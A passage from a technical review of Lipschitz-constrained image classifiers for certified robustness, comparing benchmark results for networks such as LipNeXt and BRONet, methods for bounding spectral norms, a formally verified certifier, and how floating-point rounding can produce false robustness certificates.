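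The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the neurons and leaves the rest unchanged, which reached 73.2%. Taking the absolute value of half the neurons is equivalent to pairwise sorting up to a rotation, and these two versions reached 72.9% and 72.7%. The gain from using three quarters instead of half is therefore little more than the difference between two equivalent versions.

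The main comparison is with two earlier networks. LiResNet, from 2023, estimates its Lipschitz constant during training and penalises large values, rather than fixing the constant at 1. BRONet, from 2025, uses the BRO reflections. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, first on unperturbed images and then certified at three Euclidean radii. Hu and colleagues took the figures for LiResNet, and those for BRONet with generated images, from the BRONet paper.

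| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
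| LipNeXt | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

In 2020, BCP certified 51.3% at the smallest radius. LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at that radius and by 3.4 at the largest when the networks are similar in size and neither uses generated images. On Tiny ImageNet, BCP certified 20.1%, BRONet 29.0% with 75 million parameters, and LipNeXt 35.0% with 256 million.

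On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. Each cell in the last two columns gives accuracy on unperturbed images, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | Not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | Not reported |
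| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 points at the smaller radius and 8 at the larger. The 3-point lead is over networks trained without generated images. BRONet trained with such images is only 0.5 points behind the largest LipNeXt and slightly ahead of the one with a billion parameters, although it is less than a tenth the size of either. The 8-point lead is over a LiResNet with one fortieth of the parameters.

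Size did help in a more controlled test on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1. Each doubling of the parameters by widening the layers added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, reaching 30.0% with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers helped less, raising certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%. The billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 for BRONet, because it used low-precision arithmetic and no Fourier transforms.

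### More training data

On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its accuracy on unperturbed images but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model raised the larger network's certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii.

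These gains are much larger than the differences between constructions. Hu and colleagues list results for seven earlier ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, including the Cayley transform, LOT and BRO, with all the networks trained with generated images. At 36/255, the networks' certified accuracies range only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRONet gained 7.7 points from the generated images, about four times that range. Published comparisons can therefore be misleading if only one of the networks had the additional data.

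Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Prach and Lampert measured how the amount of training data affects certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy grew with the logarithm of the training set's size, by about 5% for each doubling. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would require sixteen times as much data, so Brau and colleagues doubt that the trend can continue indefinitely.

### Does a small Lipschitz constant limit accuracy?

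A classifier can have a low Lipschitz constant and still separate classes well, although critics of these networks argue otherwise. Dividing all of a classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. A low constant limits the margins, but this restricts accuracy only when the training loss also requires margins large enough to certify a chosen radius.

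This demand strongly affects accuracy on ImageNet. The LipNeXt with two billion parameters classifies 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Both versions have the same architecture and the same limit of 1 on their Lipschitz constant.

The errors at 36/255 are unlikely to be explained by images from different classes lying too close together to be certified. Two inputs certified in different classes must be more than 72/255 apart. Two CIFAR-10 images exactly that far apart typically differ by about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps per value, and photographs of different objects are almost never so similar. Leino and colleagues proved that a function with a small enough global constant exists for any finite set of images in which those from different classes are more than 72/255 apart. Finding one that also works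 on new images is harder, and the large gains from additional data suggest that this is a major part of the difficulty.

The objection is stronger against constraints on individual layers. A plain ReLU network whose layers have norm 1 cannot represent some functions that a 1-Lipschitz classifier might need. Sorting and residual blocks recover many of them, and in the MNIST experiments of Anil and colleagues, constrained networks with sorting were more accurate on unperturbed images than those with ReLU.

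Limiting the slope can improve accuracy when the data are noisy. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) compared unconstrained ReLU networks with sorting networks in small experiments. The ReLU networks fitted a noise-free function slightly better. With noisy data, however, they overfitted and became less accurate, and their Lipschitz constant reached almost 2.7. The sorting networks did not overfit.

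Still, certified networks are far less accurate than ordinary ones on large datasets. Ordinary classifiers passed 80% accuracy on ImageNet years ago. The best LipNeXt in the table classifies 57.0% of the unperturbed images correctly, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is 41.2%.

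## Whether the computed radius can be trusted

The certificates for all of these networks rest on theorems about exact Lipschitz constants, but a program uses estimates and rounded numbers. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so underestimating the constant makes the radius too large and can produce false certificates.

The ReLU step adds no error of this kind, because its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 and max(0, x) returns either x or 0 without rounding. In a ReLU network, such errors can come from the linear layers, where the program must estimate a spectral norm and add up hundreds or thousands of rounded products.

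### Power iteration

Lee and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, estimate spectral norms by power iteration. Starting from a vector u of length 1, each iteration computes

v = Wu/‖Wu‖, then u = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖,

and the estimate is v · Wu. This estimate is never more than ‖Wu‖, the factor by which W stretches this particular u, while the spectral norm is the largest such factor for any vector. Power iteration therefore approaches the norm from below, and stopping early overstates the certified radius.

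The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.9 has spectral norm 2. Starting from a vector with two equal components, one step of power iteration gives v = (0.725, 0.689), u = (0.742, 0.670) and an estimate of 1.953. This underestimate makes the certified radius 2.4% too large, and ten such layers make it about 27% too large. The estimate converges slowly because the matrix stretches both directions almost equally, so each iteration shrinks the second component relative to the first by less than 10%.

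Lee and colleagues run one iteration per batch during training, which they consider enough because each step changes the weights only slightly. An underestimate at this stage can make training less effective but does not produce a false certificate. For testing, they run the iteration until it converges.

Even then, the estimate is a lower bound, and it can rise so slowly that a program stops before it has converged. In this example, a program that stops once the estimate changes by less than 0.1% does so after twelve iterations, at 1.992, which is 0.4% too low. The same error in each of ten layers would inflate the radius by about 4%.

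### Gram iteration

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It starts with M₀ = W and repeatedly computes

Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ.

Each step squares the spectral norm, so ‖Mₙ‖ is ‖W‖ raised to the power 2ⁿ. The Frobenius norm ‖Mₙ‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the root of order 2ⁿ gives

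‖W‖ ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

The table compares the two methods on the same matrix.

| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.953 | 2.321 |
| 2 | 1.958 | 2.131 |
| 3 | 1.963 | 2.046 |
| 4 | 1.968 | 2.011 |
| 5 | 1.972 | 2.001 |
| 6 | 1.976 | 2.00002 |

Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certified radius too small, which is safe. Gram iteration also converges quickly. The Frobenius norm of an n by n matrix is at most √n times its spectral norm, and each iteration replaces this factor with its square root. For n = 512, the bound on the spectral norm can be up to 22.6 times the true value before the first iteration, but is at most 0.08% too large after twelve. However, each iteration multiplies two matrices, which takes more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector.

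### A formally verified certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier around Gram iteration and proved its code correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether a program meets its specification. If the program certifies an output at radius ε, the specification requires that the network predict the same class for every input within ε of any input that produces this output.

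The proof covers each step of the calculation: the upper bounds on the spectral norms, their product, the row differences in the last layer and the final comparison with the margin. But Tobler and colleagues assumed three standard results without proving them in Dafny, namely the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about matrix norms that Gram iteration depends on.

The program computes with exact fractions. Since the entries of Mᵢ would soon need an enormous number of digits, it rescales the matrix at every iteration, cuts the entries off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. Square roots are usually not fractions, so it replaces them with upper bounds from an ancient method that repeatedly changes a guess r for √x to (r + x/r)/2. The new guess is never too small, because

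(r + x/r)/2 − √x = (r − √x)²/(2r) ≥ 0.

On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the certifier proved 95.74% of the predictions stable at a radius of 0.3. Attacks showed that the true share was at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but certifying each output afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

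### Errors in published code

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues released for GloRo nets. The program could underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with small weights. It could certify an output in which all classes had the same score, although the slightest change might break the tie. With extremely small weights, rounding could reduce a Lipschitz constant to zero, which would make every prediction look stable at any radius.

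To demonstrate the underestimate, Tobler and colleagues altered the weights of an ordinary MNIST network without meaningfully changing its Lipschitz constant. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within this distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682. So at most about 13% of the images were both correctly classified and stable. The share of images with adversarial examples (86.82%) was smaller than the certified share (98.42%), although Brau and colleagues write that it was greater.

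The flaws seem to matter little for networks that nobody has tampered with. On three networks with ordinary GloRo training, the share of predictions certified by the released program was only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points higher than the share certified by the verified one. Tobler and colleagues conclude that the released program is good enough for training, but that a verified program should issue the certificates in safety-critical uses.

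A network designed to be 1-Lipschitz can also fail to be 1-Lipschitz because of its code. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) report in the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* that the published code for one type of orthogonal convolution did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers, at least in their architecture. Power iteration can reveal such a failure because it gives a lower bound on a layer's Lipschitz constant, so a layer whose estimate is clearly above 1 cannot be 1-Lipschitz.

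They also describe a quicker check, which is to compute the average squared distance of a layer's outputs from their mean over a batch of inputs. For a 1-Lipschitz layer f, this cannot exceed the average squared distance of the inputs from their own mean μ. Each output is no further from f(μ) than its input is from μ, and the average squared distance to the outputs is smallest when measured from their mean. An increase therefore reveals an error, but a faulty layer can still pass the check, because the batch may not contain the directions that the layer stretches.

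### Rounding in the network itself

The verified certifier does exact arithmetic, but its proof assumes that the network does too. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. If a program adds a million to 0.281 and then subtracts a million, the result is 0.25. For 0.282, the result is 0.3125. In exact arithmetic, this calculation would return each number unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but rounding increases the difference between the two numbers from 0.001 to 0.0625.

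Two inputs can lie even closer to the point where the rounding switches, one on either side of it, and their outputs will still differ by 0.0625. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network run in floating point is therefore not a Lipschitz function, so a larger constant cannot solve the problem.

Such small errors can produce false certificates despite the looseness of Lipschitz bounds. Murray tested three networks from the evaluation of the verified certifier and found false certificates for all of them, at tiny radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii normally used for these networks, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates.

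The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. He added large biases to the last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect on the outputs, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same because they do not depend on biases. In floating point the large numbers cause rounding errors, as in the example with a million. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at a radius of 0.3 were provably false. So were 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 370 for CIFAR-10.

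### A certificate that includes rounding

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. For each rival class, the margin that the floating-point network computes at x must satisfy

margin − Lε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of this margin, E(x) bounds its rounding error at x, and E(ball) bounds its rounding error anywhere in the perturbation ball. The test needs both terms because the argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, uses the Lipschitz constant to reach another point in the ball, and then returns to the computed margin there.

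The error bounds come from a second radius D, which limits the distance between the exact and the computed values of a layer. D is zero at the input. Apart from a negligible term for extremely small numbers, a linear layer with n inputs changes it to

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) D + κ‖|W|‖ r + u‖b‖.

Here r bounds the length of the layer's exact input vector, |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, and κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The layer multiplies the existing error by roughly its spectral norm and adds new error proportional to the size of the numbers it processes. ReLU leaves D unchanged for the same reason it leaves the perturbation radius unchanged. The program also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

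The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for 32-bit networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured values to tighten the error bounds. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, here in 62 classes, and HIGGS contains particle physics data.

| Dataset | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
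| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Accounting for rounding errors removes few certified predictions except on CIFAR-10. These errors grow with the norm of the input vector, which is about 200 times the radius to be certified for CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers. The measurements recovered more than half of the predictions lost on CIFAR-10, so much of the loss came from loose error bounds. The loss therefore does not mean that rounding makes half of the certified predictions unstable.

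Accounting for rounding can reduce the share of images certified far more for other verifiers. DeepPoly, which bounds each ReLU by straight lines, certified 41.26% of the CIFAR-10 images when Murray ignored rounding in the network and 3.00% when he included most of it. DeepPoly only had to cover an ℓ∞ cube inside the Euclidean ball, which is an easier task. Murray attributes the difference to how errors accumulate, since DeepPoly allows for rounding in every product of its analysis, while his method subtracts a single amount from the margin.

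Murray also made Gram iteration faster by multiplying the matrices in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven bound on the rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network, computing all the norms took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours, and the results differed from the earlier bounds by less than one part in ten billion.

Neither certifier offers a complete guarantee. Tobler and colleagues proved their program correct, but their proof assumes that the network computes with exact arithmetic. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theorems, which account for the network's rounding, but the Python program that applies them has not been proved correct. The theorems also assume standard rounding, which some software and hardware don't follow.

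### Low-precision networks

Brau and colleagues raise a related question about LipNeXt's low-precision training. The network's Lipschitz constant is 1 only if its weight matrices are orthogonal, and rounding can leave their norms slightly above 1. If each of 100 matrices had a norm of 1.001, the product of the norms would be about 1.105, and a program that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 would overstate the certified radius by about 10%. A developer can correct for this after training by computing upper bounds on the norms of the stored matrices in higher precision.

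A finished network is harder to certify when it runs in low precision. In a 16-bit format with u = 2⁻¹¹, κ is about 3.5 for a layer with 3,072 inputs, compared with 0.0002 in the 32-bit format. The error bound is then larger than the values themselves, and Murray's method certified no predictions for any of the 16-bit networks. This failure is partly due to the worst-case analysis, but the errors are also larger in practice. At 16 bits, Murray found false certificates from the verified certifier at radii of up to about 0.009, which is 6% of the usual radius of 36/255.

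Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which reduces the error considerably. Murray expects that analyzing this mixed arithmetic would make certificates possible for low-precision networks, but leaves the analysis to future work.
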